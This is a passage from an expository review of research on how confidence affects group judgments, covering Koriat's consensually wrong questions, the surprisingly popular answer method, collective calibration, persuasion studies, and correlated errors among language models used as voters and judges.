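Participants matched their partner's confidence in both conditions. In one, they got no feedback about who was right, and their choices about the second look changed along with their reports, which suggests that their actual confidence had changed. In the other, they got feedback on every trial, and the more confident answer automatically became the joint decision. Their reports changed but their choices about the second look did not, so they seem to have changed only the confidence they reported.

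Those participants had a good reason to adjust their reports, because an overconfident partner would otherwise settle most disagreements. When partners are equally accurate, reporting higher confidence restores the balance. But a less accurate person who did the same would gain influence over decisions that their partner should make. A person's confidence report can therefore depend on their partner as well as on their evidence.

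### Can a rule replace the conversation?

If talking mainly serves to identify the more confident partner, a program could do that instead and select that partner's answer. Asher Koriat had already found that this highest-confidence rule can beat the better of two equally reliable people who never meet. *Does interaction matter* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) tested the rule on partners who differed in ability and compared it with the partners' own joint decisions.

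The researchers used data from 29 pairs of men who did the faint-target task for 256 trials and rated their confidence each time. When a pair disagreed, the computer asked one partner, chosen at random, to decide for both. In 14 pairs, the chosen partner saw only the two answers and ratings. In the other 15, the partners could also talk. Afterwards, the researchers worked out what each pair would have answered if it had always gone with the more confident partner.

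The rule beat the better member when the weaker member's sensitivity was more than about 60% of the better one's, and did worse below that. This threshold is higher than the theoretical 41%, probably because people's confidence ratings only roughly approximate the ratio in the model. The ratings were weakly related to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.16.

Real pairs were about as accurate as the rule when the weaker partner had more than 80% of the better one's sensitivity, and more accurate than the rule when the partners were less equal. The pairs tended to follow the partner with better discrimination, which the rule doesn't take into account. Differences in discrimination between partners explained about 30% of the variation in whom the pairs followed.

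Bang and colleagues conclude that the rule cannot fully replace interaction. But the pairs who talked did not differ significantly from those who only saw each other's ratings, so the advantage over the rule seems to come from letting people judge how far to trust a rating, not from conversation. Everyone also got feedback on every trial, which would have helped them learn whose confidence to believe. Without that feedback, the advantage might be smaller.

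Conversation can still help partners agree on what their words mean. Bang and colleagues cite an analysis of the conversations from the 2010 study. It found that pairs gained more when both partners used the same family of expressions, such as "very sure" and "slightly sure", than when one partner spoke of being sure and the other of knowing.

A program can also match two people's confidence mechanically, by adjusting their ratings to have the same average and spread. Bang and colleagues found that this made the highest-confidence rule slightly more accurate when the weaker partner had more than 60% of the better one's sensitivity, and slightly less accurate otherwise. For unequal partners, the difference in average confidence partly reflected a real difference in ability, and the adjustment removed that information.

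## When confidence follows the crowd instead of the truth

Partners who shared their confidence about a faint target did worse than the better partner alone when one of them was much less able. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, showed that the more confident person can also mislead an equally able partner on questions that most people get wrong. For example, many people think that the capital of Australia is Sydney rather than Canberra, and when two people disagree about it, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

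A question like this, which most people get wrong, is called consensually wrong. A consensually correct question is one that most people get right, such as whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen.

### Why the popular answer feels more certain

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, explains the pattern with what he calls the self-consistency model of confidence. It makes four assumptions about people who choose between two answers:

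1. They call to mind a small sample of cues, such as facts, associations and impressions. For the Australian capital, one cue might be how often they have heard of each city.
2. They choose the answer that most of these cues support.
3. Their confidence reflects how consistently the cues support it, so five cues out of five make them surer than three out of five.
4. People with similar experience draw their cues from roughly the same pool, although each person draws a different handful.

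If most of the cues in the pool favour Sydney, most people will choose Sydney, and their cues will tend to agree with each other more than the cues of people who choose Canberra. Confidence therefore follows how popular an answer is. It usually follows correctness too, but only because most cues point to the correct answer on most questions.

Suppose 70% of the cues in the pool favour Sydney, and each person draws five at random and chooses the answer that most of them support. About 84% of people will choose Sydney, with an average of 77% of their cues supporting it. The other 16% will choose Canberra, the correct answer, with an average of only 64% of their cues supporting it. If two people follow whoever has the more consistent cues, and toss a coin when they tie, they will choose Canberra only 10% of the time, compared with 16% for one person alone. If the pool favoured the correct answer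 by the same margin, the same rule would raise accuracy from 84% to 90%.

Koriat cites studies of word matching, general knowledge, memory for sentences and visual judgment. In all of them, people were more confident in an answer when more of the other participants had chosen it, although nobody had told them what the others chose. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy on questions that most participants got right, and with lower accuracy on questions that most got wrong.

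### When the surer person is usually wrong

To see what this means for groups, Koriat took participants who had answered alone and never met, and paired those of similar accuracy. He rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread, then applied the highest-confidence rule, which he calls "maximum-confidence slating". The table shows how often each answer was right.

| Questions | Better member | Worse member | Surer member on each question | Less sure member on each question |
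|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint target | 67.8% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Which country is larger | 78.4% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Which country has more people | 79.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines and shapes, consensually correct | 82.5% | 82.6% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes, consensually wrong | 26.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 31.9% |
| General knowledge, consensually correct | 80.6% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
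| General knowledge, consensually wrong | 23.1% | 22.7% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

For the tasks in the first three rows, Koriat wanted questions that were representative of their subject, so he paired European countries at random, for example, instead of looking for surprising comparisons. The rule beat the better member of the pair in all three tasks. In the faint-target task, it did so for 18 of the 19 pairs, and adding a third person raised its accuracy to 71.9%.

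Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. Koriat deliberately included many comparisons that people get wrong. On those, the surer member's answers were significantly less accurate than even the worse member's, and the best policy was to follow whoever was less sure. The general-knowledge questions gave a similar pattern, but according to the supplement to Koriat's paper, on questions most people got wrong, the surer member's answers were not significantly less accurate than the better member's.

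The rule still helps if misleading questions are rare. On the lines and shapes, its accuracy was 3.4 points higher than the better member's when a question was consensually correct and 6.7 points lower when the question was consensually wrong. It therefore beats the better member overall as long as fewer than about a third of the questions are consensually wrong. For the shapes alone, 40% were consensually wrong, and the rule's overall accuracy works out to 61.0%, just below the better member's 61.3%.

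### Discussion strengthens the pattern

Partners who talk might catch a misleading question by comparing their reasons. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat tested this with 40 pairs who judged lines and another 40 pairs who judged statements about geography. Each person answered alone, and then the partners talked, with no time limit, until they agreed. One misleading statement was that Lima, Peru, is west of Miami, Florida. Many people believe it because they picture South America directly below North America, but Lima is farther east.

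On the consensually correct geography questions, accuracy rose from 79.5% when participants answered alone to 88.8% after discussion. On the consensually wrong ones, it fell from 34.1% to 21.1%. When participants later answered these questions alone again, they scored 25.7%, so some of the loss persisted. The experiment with lines showed the same pattern. Across all questions, discussion made no significant difference in either experiment, so someone looking only at overall accuracy would miss two large effects in opposite directions.

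Discussion also made people surer of their mistakes. When pairs agreed on a wrong answer to a question about lines that most people answered wrong, their average confidence rose from 72% when they had answered alone to 80%. For geography questions of the same kind, it rose from 80% to 84%.

Following the more confident partner explains only part of this. When partners disagreed, they chose the more confident one's answer 58% of the time for lines and 65% for geography. Discussion helped more than always taking the more confident partner's answer would have on questions most people answer correctly, and hurt more on questions most people get wrong. Koriat attributes this to partners bringing different cues from the same pool. If the pool is misleading, combining their cues strengthens the case for the wrong answer.

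The 2015 results also weaken the case for the rule. With real pairs, the rule scored significantly below the better member, even on questions that most people answer correctly. Koriat suggests this is because, unlike in 2012, he had not matched the partners for accuracy. Neither task let partners prove an answer to each other on the spot, so the results may not apply to problems where they can.

### Why good calibration does not prevent it

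An agent can be perfectly calibrated across a set of questions and still, on some of them, be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For example, a hypothetical agent answers 100 two-option questions and always states either 90% or 60% confidence.

| Questions | Right when it states 90% | Right when it states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 consensually correct | 54 of 55 | 22 of 35 |
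| 10 consensually wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All 100 | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 |

The bottom row is exactly calibrated, so its expected calibration error is zero. Its discrimination looks reasonable, with an AUROC of 0.71. But on the ten consensually wrong questions, the agent is more accurate when it is less confident. Five of its six most confident errors are on those questions.

These errors do more harm in a group, because other agents make them too. Suppose three agents have this record, and their answers are independent within each type of question. When all three give the same answer with 90% confidence, the log-odds rule gives odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. These shared answers are actually right 94.0% of the time, so the group is badly overconfident even though each agent is calibrated. Nearly all of the errors are on consensually wrong questions.

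The group has no answer key, and its members can't use agreement to identify the ten questions, because the majority supports the wrong answer on them. Confidence doesn't help much either. In the line experiment, participants were right on only 33% of the consensually wrong questions, but their average confidence was 72%. They were more confident on the consensually correct questions, but apparently mostly because more of them agreed there. When Koriat compared four geography questions of each type with similar levels of agreement, average confidence was 83.9% on the consensually correct ones and 80.5% on the consensually wrong ones.

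### Averaging limits the overconfidence

One remedy is to average everyone's confidence instead of adopting the highest. If one person is 90% sure that Australia's capital is Sydney and another is 60% sure it is Canberra, which leaves 40% for Sydney, the average for Sydney is 65%. Since the capital is Canberra, averaging reduces the squared error used in the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.42.

In *How the "Wisdom of the Inner Crowd" Can Boost Accuracy*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues simulated pairs of judgments on questions with different chances of a correct answer. Averaging gave a better Brier score than a single judgment at every level of difficulty. Taking the higher confidence beat averaging only when the chance of a correct answer was above about 60%. With uncorrelated judgments and a 20% chance of a correct answer, averaging improved the Brier score by 0.03, while taking the higher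 confidence worsened it by 0.09.

Averaging also did better in three sets of real data, but there both judgments came from the same person at different times, and the researchers scored the quality of the confidence rather than whether the chosen answer was right. When two people choose between two options, the average always favours the surer person's answer. The pair in the example therefore still wrongly chooses Sydney, but with less confidence, which matters if someone else will decide whether to act on the answer.

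Litvinova and colleagues' simulation modelled each judgment as one noisy signal instead of a handful of separate cues, and confidence was still higher for wrong answers than for right ones on the misleading questions. This reversal is therefore better evidence that confidence can follow the majority than that people sample cues as Koriat describes.

### Asking people how others will vote

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proved that votes and confidence are sometimes not enough to find the right answer, even when every voter reasons perfectly. Its two example questions are whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (no, Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (yes).

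In their model, voters know the starting odds of each answer and how people would vote if it were true. Each voter also has one private clue, which determines their vote. For Philadelphia, the starting probability of yes is 7/12. If yes were true, 20 out of 21 people would vote yes. Since it is false, two thirds do. By Bayes' theorem, someone who votes yes should have a confidence of

(7/12 × 20/21) ÷ (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

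For Columbia, the starting probability of yes is 1/3. Two thirds of people vote yes if it is true and one sixth if it is false. These different assumptions lead to identical votes and identical confidence:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
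| Correct answer | no | yes |

A majority vote gives yes for both cities, while the highest-confidence rule and the log-odds vote give no for both. Any rule that uses only the first three rows must give both cities the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong. The log-odds vote fails even though every voter is calibrated, because each voter's confidence includes the same starting odds and the vote counts those odds once per voter instead of only once.

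The fourth row distinguishes the two questions. Prelec and colleagues ask each person to predict how others will vote, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For Philadelphia, voters expect 81% to vote yes and only 67% do, so the surprisingly popular answer is no. For Columbia, they expect 42% to vote yes and more do, so the answer is yes.

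Real voters behaved similarly. Those who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who knew better expected to be in the minority. A minority can win under this method because its members know the common mistake as well as the right answer.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions with confidence measurements, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

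The art prices show how a panel of experts can do worse than its individual members. Most works are cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a painting will reasonably guess a low price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only about 10% of the time. Each professional had used the same general knowledge about prices, so the vote counted that knowledge repeatedly.

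If nobody has the missing evidence, the surprisingly popular answer can be as wrong as the popular one. The method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted a nearly even vote. It is most reliable in large crowds. A panel of three can split in only a few ways, so its actual vote share is too coarse to compare closely with predictions. A member could also help a favored answer win by predicting too few votes for it, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest predictions.

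### Language models share many of their mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share misleading cues. There is good evidence that they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

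Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company. They note that Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and includes the probabilities models give to each option. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore produce a less varied group than it appears. Shared errors also make one model a poor check on another. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model that judged weaker models overstated their accuracy, because it marked an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

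More recent models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. If models with these accuracies had made independent errors, a majority vote should have been right about 98% of the time.

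For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule can recover those correct answers without supervision. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, since the only rule they report is a majority vote with equal weights.

Models that judge other models' work also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers. The average correlation between the errors of leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini. Between a leading model and a model with downloadable weights, it was only 0.07. Mixing the two kinds adds more independent evidence, but the more independent panel's majority vote was not always the most accurate, because some of the added judges were weaker.

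Adding similar judges brings little benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the number of independent votes in a panel levelled off between 2.3 and 3.1 as the researchers added judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible trios from the five best small models. The best trio was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

Some apparent errors are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Several of the hardest questions about Colombian law were also unfair or ambiguous, and two depended on a document the models had not seen. Near-unanimous disagreement with an answer key is a reason to check the key. But such questions are rare and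 can't account for the large overlap in ordinary errors.

Most of these studies measure which answers models choose, not how confident they are, so they establish only half of Koriat's pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to establishing the other half. In that study, three language models judged cases that another automated judge had got wrong with high confidence, and the middle of their three verdicts repeated the error in 82 of 83 cases. Faulty labels or the way the researchers selected the cases may partly explain such a high figure, but the result suggests that a second opinion from similar models may be least useful when the first judge is confidently wrong.

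### When a program treats agreement as evidence

The program in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* relies on agreement even more than an ordinary vote does. Without using an answer key, it weights each of its nine small models based on how often that model's answers fit with those of the others. This works if the answers models agree on are usually correct, as they were on this test, where the program slightly outscored the best single model.

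The program made most of its mistakes on questions where agreement among the models was misleading. When the correct answer was the models' clear favourite, the program chose it 95.7% of the time. On another third of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer but it was not the clear favourite, and the program was right 55.5% of the time. That is far better than the 6.2% a majority vote achieved, but far below the program's average confidence of 99.1% across all questions.

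Counting each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence instead of eight lowered average confidence to 91.7%, still about 15 points above accuracy, which stayed at about 77%. Shared errors probably explain some of the remaining gap. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 points more often than if their errors were independent. This was as true of models from different families as of models from the same family.

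Confidence taken from repeated samples of a single model has the same weakness, because it measures how much the samples agree. If a model answers Sydney in 70 of 100 samples, another thousand samples would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but wouldn't show that Sydney is wrong.

Koriat tested a human version of this in 2012. Fifty students judged the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and for each question he kept the answer the student was more confident in. On questions most people got right, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. On questions most people got wrong, accuracy fell from 25.0% to 24.1%, which was not statistically significant. Both effects were smaller than when he chose between different people's answers, which were much less alike. A person's second answer adds little new information, and the same is probably true of a model's.

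The surprisingly popular answer has not solved the problem for language models so far. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that it did no better than a majority vote. The paper calculated the expected votes from correlations between the models' answers instead of asking the models to predict each other's votes. It suggests that the method didn't help because language models have less of the systematic bias it corrects in people, but the measurements of shared errors make that explanation hard to accept in general. A variant from *Beyond Majority Voting* did help the nine small models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, where it scored 69.1%, better than a majority vote but below the best single model.

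## Why listeners follow confident speakers, and when knowledge wins

A confident member who is wrong can mislead a group because people often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic.

Following the more confident speaker is often reasonable. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and told her which is better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably speak more confidently, and Ben will do well to go along with her even if she never mentions her sister. This works because they both want a good meal, so Ava has no reason to exaggerate, and because her confidence reflects how much she knows. A used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years has a reason to exaggerate.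 Honest speakers can also mislead if they don't realise how little they know.

### Following the better-informed partner

Pulford and colleagues tested whether the heuristic leads pairs to choose the better-informed partner's answer. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. Each partner had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other couldn't see. On most trials, one partner's likeness was good and the other's didn't closely resemble anyone. The partners talked for up to two minutes, and then each chose a face. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the suspect, 20 pence if they agreed on someone else, and nothing if they disagreed.

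In a pilot study, people working alone picked the suspect 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% of the time with a poor one. Students with a poor likeness picked the suspect 60% of the time after talking to a partner with a good one. Those partners were right only 66% of the time, so the students with a poor likeness also influenced them somewhat.

In the second experiment, another 41 pairs did an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The researchers secretly gave the partners slightly different targets so that only one had strong evidence. Both partners chose the answer that the strong evidence supported on 86% of trials, while people with strong evidence in the pilot study chose it 91% of the time. After each trial, partners with strong evidence reported an average confidence of 84%, compared with 68% for their partners.

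A third experiment found similar effects whether partners talked face to face or sent instant messages, so people don't need to see or hear each other to recognise who knows more. Partners with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, which may itself be persuasive. In the first experiment, pairs chose the first answer suggested about two and a half times as often as a different one.

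These experiments varied the partners' evidence, not their confidence. The partners could also describe what they saw, so some of their influence may have come from better descriptions. A cleaner test would compare speakers who are equally accurate and differ only in confidence.

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. A press release from Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, describes a version with 24 stocks in which two thirds of the students would rather have hired the more confident advisor. Both advisors had been right about the same number of stocks, but most students thought the overconfident one knew more.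 In the third experiment, the advisors' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made.

### When listeners learn about the errors

Confidence can backfire once listeners discover a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. The magazine *The Psychologist* describes an experiment with two witnesses to a car accident. At first, people found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the hesitant one more credible.

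In a 2008 study, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the speaker. After that, they trust witnesses who have been confident when right and unsure when wrong. The researchers call this good calibration, although the strict term is discrimination.

The students' preference for the overconfident financial advisor seems to contradict this account. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference depended on how easily people could judge the speaker's record. They asked participants to estimate people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from an advisor who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The advisor was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row, and stated either high confidence, averaging 95%, or low confidence, averaging 30%.

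In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They rated confident advisors who had been wrong as less credible than hesitant advisors who had been just as wrong, with averages of 2.23 and 2.84. Among advisors who had been right, the confident ones scored higher, by 4.00 to 3.67.

The second study, with 377 participants, varied access to feedback on the advisor's accuracy. Some participants got this feedback for free, some never got it, and some could give up a prize-draw ticket to get it. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

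| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Influence of confident advisors | Influence of hesitant advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the differences in the other two rows are. Without feedback, participants followed confident advisors more closely whether or not the advice was right. When feedback was for sale, participants bought it for only about a fifth of the photographs. Confidence also made them less likely to check the advice. Those with a confident advisor bought feedback 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for those with a hesitant advisor.

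The penalty for overconfidence was also weaker in practice than the credibility ratings suggest. Free feedback removed most of the confident advisors' extra influence, but even when they were wrong, they did not have significantly less influence than hesitant ones. Advisors who were wrong about every photograph still moved participants about halfway toward their advice, although part of this shift came before participants had seen much feedback.

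Some listeners distrust high confidence from the start. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation involved little uncertainty.

### When someone can demonstrate the answer

Even listeners who know nothing about a speaker's record can sometimes check the answer itself. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. Someone who knows it costs 5 cents can point out that a $1.05 bat costs a dollar more than a 5-cent ball, and that together they cost $1.10.

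Psychologists call problems like this intellective, meaning that they have a demonstrably correct answer within a system such as mathematics or logic. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, takes this definition from Laughlin and Ellis (1986). Judgmental problems, such as deciding which face a sketch resembles, are at the other extreme. When groups discuss an intellective problem, one member who understands it often persuades everyone else, a pattern known as "truth wins".

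Earlier work suggested that confidence matters even for these problems. Some of the problems in Zarnoth and Sniezek's (1997) study of pairs, *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, were easy mathematics. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Always following the more confident member would have given 24 correct answers out of 36, and the real pairs gave at most 29.

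Trouche and colleagues tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones. After each answer, the student read an argument, supposedly from another participant, that showed no sign of confidence. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. Students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer did not switch in any of 35 cases.

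Their next experiment, run online, used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that the answer depends on whether Linda is married.

Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading the correct argument. The more confident half were no more resistant, with 42% switching compared with 36% of the less confident half. The argument's wording doesn't explain its success. In a variation, the question was whether a married person was looking at another married person, which does depend on whether Linda is married. The same argument was invalid there, and it persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered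 correctly.

Trouche and colleagues then had students in Switzerland discuss the original puzzle in groups. In 11 of the 22 groups they analysed, at least one member had solved it alone, and all 11 groups adopted the correct answer. In five of those groups, a single member persuaded others who had all agreed on a different answer. They excluded another group, which had rejected a member's correct solution, because it had reasonably argued that some people are neither simply married nor simply unmarried.

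The critical cases are those where a member with the correct answer was not the most confident. The correct answer won in all four such cases among the students, and in 11 of 12 when French ten-year-olds discussed two arithmetic problems. Those 15 wins in 16 cases are strong evidence that a good argument can beat confidence, though only for a few short problems with proofs that are easy to follow.

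### When a correct answer still loses

A third arithmetic problem, about a stamp collector's trades, gave a different result. In seven groups, the children with the right answer were not the most confident, and only four of those groups adopted it. The children who solved the problem could explain their reasoning, but Trouche and colleagues suggest they may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. A 1967 experiment with pairs of adults found the same pattern on a similar problem about trading a horse.

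People who are unsure may also never mention a correct answer. Trouche and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson in which people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer tended to keep quiet if they weren't very confident. Confidence also mattered more than correctness once discussion began. However, participants chose from a list of options, so some unsure members may have guessed the right answer and been unable to explain it.

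Sometimes nobody in the group knows enough to check an argument. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, discussion made children worse at a physics problem, and the more confident children persuaded the others even when they were wrong. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which the children had probably never learned, so an argument for the wrong answer may have sounded sensible to them.

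Groups also need a chance to exchange reasons. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct but surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it. The correct answer spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers.

Confidence therefore has the most influence when group members can check neither the answer nor the speaker's record during the discussion. Many factual questions are like this, including Koriat's question about Lima and Miami. The outcome then depends largely on whether the most confident members know more than the others.

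### Collective calibration

A group has collective calibration if its more accurate members are also more confident. Collective calibration compares different people on the same question, whereas individual calibration compares one person's stated confidence with their accuracy over many questions. A group can be collectively calibrated even if its members are not individually calibrated, and vice versa.

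Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and an estimate counts as correct if it is within 10. The table shows two hypothetical groups that make the same estimates but differ in their confidence.

| Member | Estimate | Confidence in the overconfident group | Confidence in the calibrated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Jonas | 80 | 80% | 60% |
| Karim | 60 | 60% | 80% |
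| Lena | 40 | 50% | 90% |

In the overconfident group, every member has long been right 20 percentage points less often than they say, so none of them is individually calibrated. On this question, though, the members with better estimates are more confident, so the group is collectively calibrated. In the other group, every member is perfectly calibrated over many questions, but this question is misleading, and the members with worse estimates are more confident.

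Before discussion, the average estimate in both groups is 70. If each member then influences the final average in proportion to their confidence, discussion improves the overconfident group's average to 75 and worsens the calibrated group's to 65.

Individual calibration helps in the long run. If all members are perfectly calibrated on the same large set of questions, each member's average confidence equals their accuracy. The more accurate members are therefore more confident on average, though not on every question.

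Collective calibration can also fail to help when members' errors would otherwise cancel. Suppose the true value is 100 and three members estimate 70, 110 and 120, which average to 100. If the group gives half of the influence to the most accurate member, who said 110, and a quarter to each of the others, the average rises to 102.5. Giving some members more influence improves the average only if their estimates are on the same side of it as the truth.

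### What happened in 969 discussions

*Wise teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) tested whether collective calibration predicts when discussion will help, using two laboratory studies that covered 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams. Silver and Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that participants first worked alone, estimating quantities such as the diameter of Neptune or the population of Madagascar and rating their confidence. They then talked in small groups for two or three minutes and each gave a new estimate. They didn't have to agree, so the researchers could compare the group's average estimate before and after discussion.

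Discussion improved the accuracy of the average on some questions, did not change it on others, and made it much worse on the rest. Groups became more accurate only about 55% to 60% of the time, but their confidence rose about 90% of the time. Participants expected the discussion to help and afterwards said that it had. So a group's increased confidence after talking is poor evidence that its answer has improved.

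The researchers calculated each group's collective calibration, meaning how closely confidence and accuracy went together across members before the discussion. Groups with higher collective calibration were more likely to improve. Silver calls it "a really strong predictor", even after accounting for how much the group knew beforehand. Discussion was also more likely to help when members correctly identified who knew the most.

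Silver and colleagues think this happens because groups listen to their most confident members. Their results fit that explanation, but they measured collective calibration rather than changing it, so the better-calibrated groups may also have differed in other ways. They also compared each group with its earlier average rather than with its best member, which is a stricter baseline.

### Choosing or training better-calibrated members

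Silver suggests that employers could ask job candidates to answer questions and say how sure they are, then choose people whose confidence matches their accuracy. Choosing people only for their confidence is riskier. In *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, Shirasuna, Honda and colleagues (2023) had about 300 people in Japan compare the populations of cities or say which country a city was in. Confidence on one question predicted accuracy on that question, but not always on another.

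The researchers then simulated groups of people who had been highly confident on one or more questions. These groups generally did well on the questions used to select them, but their accuracy sometimes dropped sharply on new ones, especially when they had been selected on only one question. Group members also tended to give similar answers, so their errors were less likely to cancel out in a majority vote.

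Practice in discussion may improve collective calibration. In *Getting more wisdom out of the crowd*, Goedde-Menke, Diecidue and colleagues put 288 students in Germany into 24 groups of 12. The students estimated six real-world percentages and rated their own competence on each question. Between some of these questions, they discussed different ones, so the researchers could test whether discussing one problem helped with a later, unrelated one. The researchers measured calibration as the correlation between competence ratings and errors across the members of a group, so it describes the group as a whole.

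Goedde-Menke and colleagues compared a simple average of students' estimates with one that gave more weight to students who rated themselves as more competent. Before any discussion, the weighted average had a mean squared error 1% higher than the simple average. After two rounds of discussion its error was 6% lower, and after four rounds 26% lower. By then the weighted average was about as accurate as a prediction market, in which participants trade on what they think the answer is. The researchers suggest that discussion shows people whether their confidence is justified and makes them think harder about how they reached an estimate.

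The evidence for the largest gain is limited. Only eight groups had four rounds of discussion before a later pair of questions, which gives 16 cases. By the researchers' standard, the group was well calibrated in 2 of those cases and poorly calibrated in none. Before any discussion, groups were well calibrated in 2 of 64 cases and poorly calibrated in 9. At every stage, most groups were neither.

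This finding is compatible with the mixed results from the 969 discussions. The students in the German experiment had not yet discussed the new question when they made their estimates, so those estimates were still independent. Discussing other problems may teach people when to be confident without letting one another's errors influence their next answer.

### A survival task where confidence didn't help

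Confidence can be too weakly related to accuracy to be useful. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki (2020) asked 119 students in Japan to imagine they had crash-landed on the moon and to rank 15 items by survival value. A box of matches, for instance, is useless because the moon has no oxygen. The students first ranked the items alone and rated their confidence in each ranking from 1 to 5. They then formed 25 groups of four or five, and each group agreed on a ranking.

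The researchers scored these rankings by adding up how many places each item was from its position in NASA experts' ranking. They also combined each group's individual rankings by formula, with and without weighting them by confidence.

| Ranking | Average error |
|---|---|
| Individual members | 46.99 |
| Combined with equal weights | 39.96 |
| Combined with confidence weights | 41.12 |
| Agreed in discussion | 36.88 |

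All three group methods did significantly better than the average individual, but none did significantly better than the others. Weighting by confidence brought no gain. Even the rankings that groups agreed on were, on average, 4.4 points worse than their best members' rankings.

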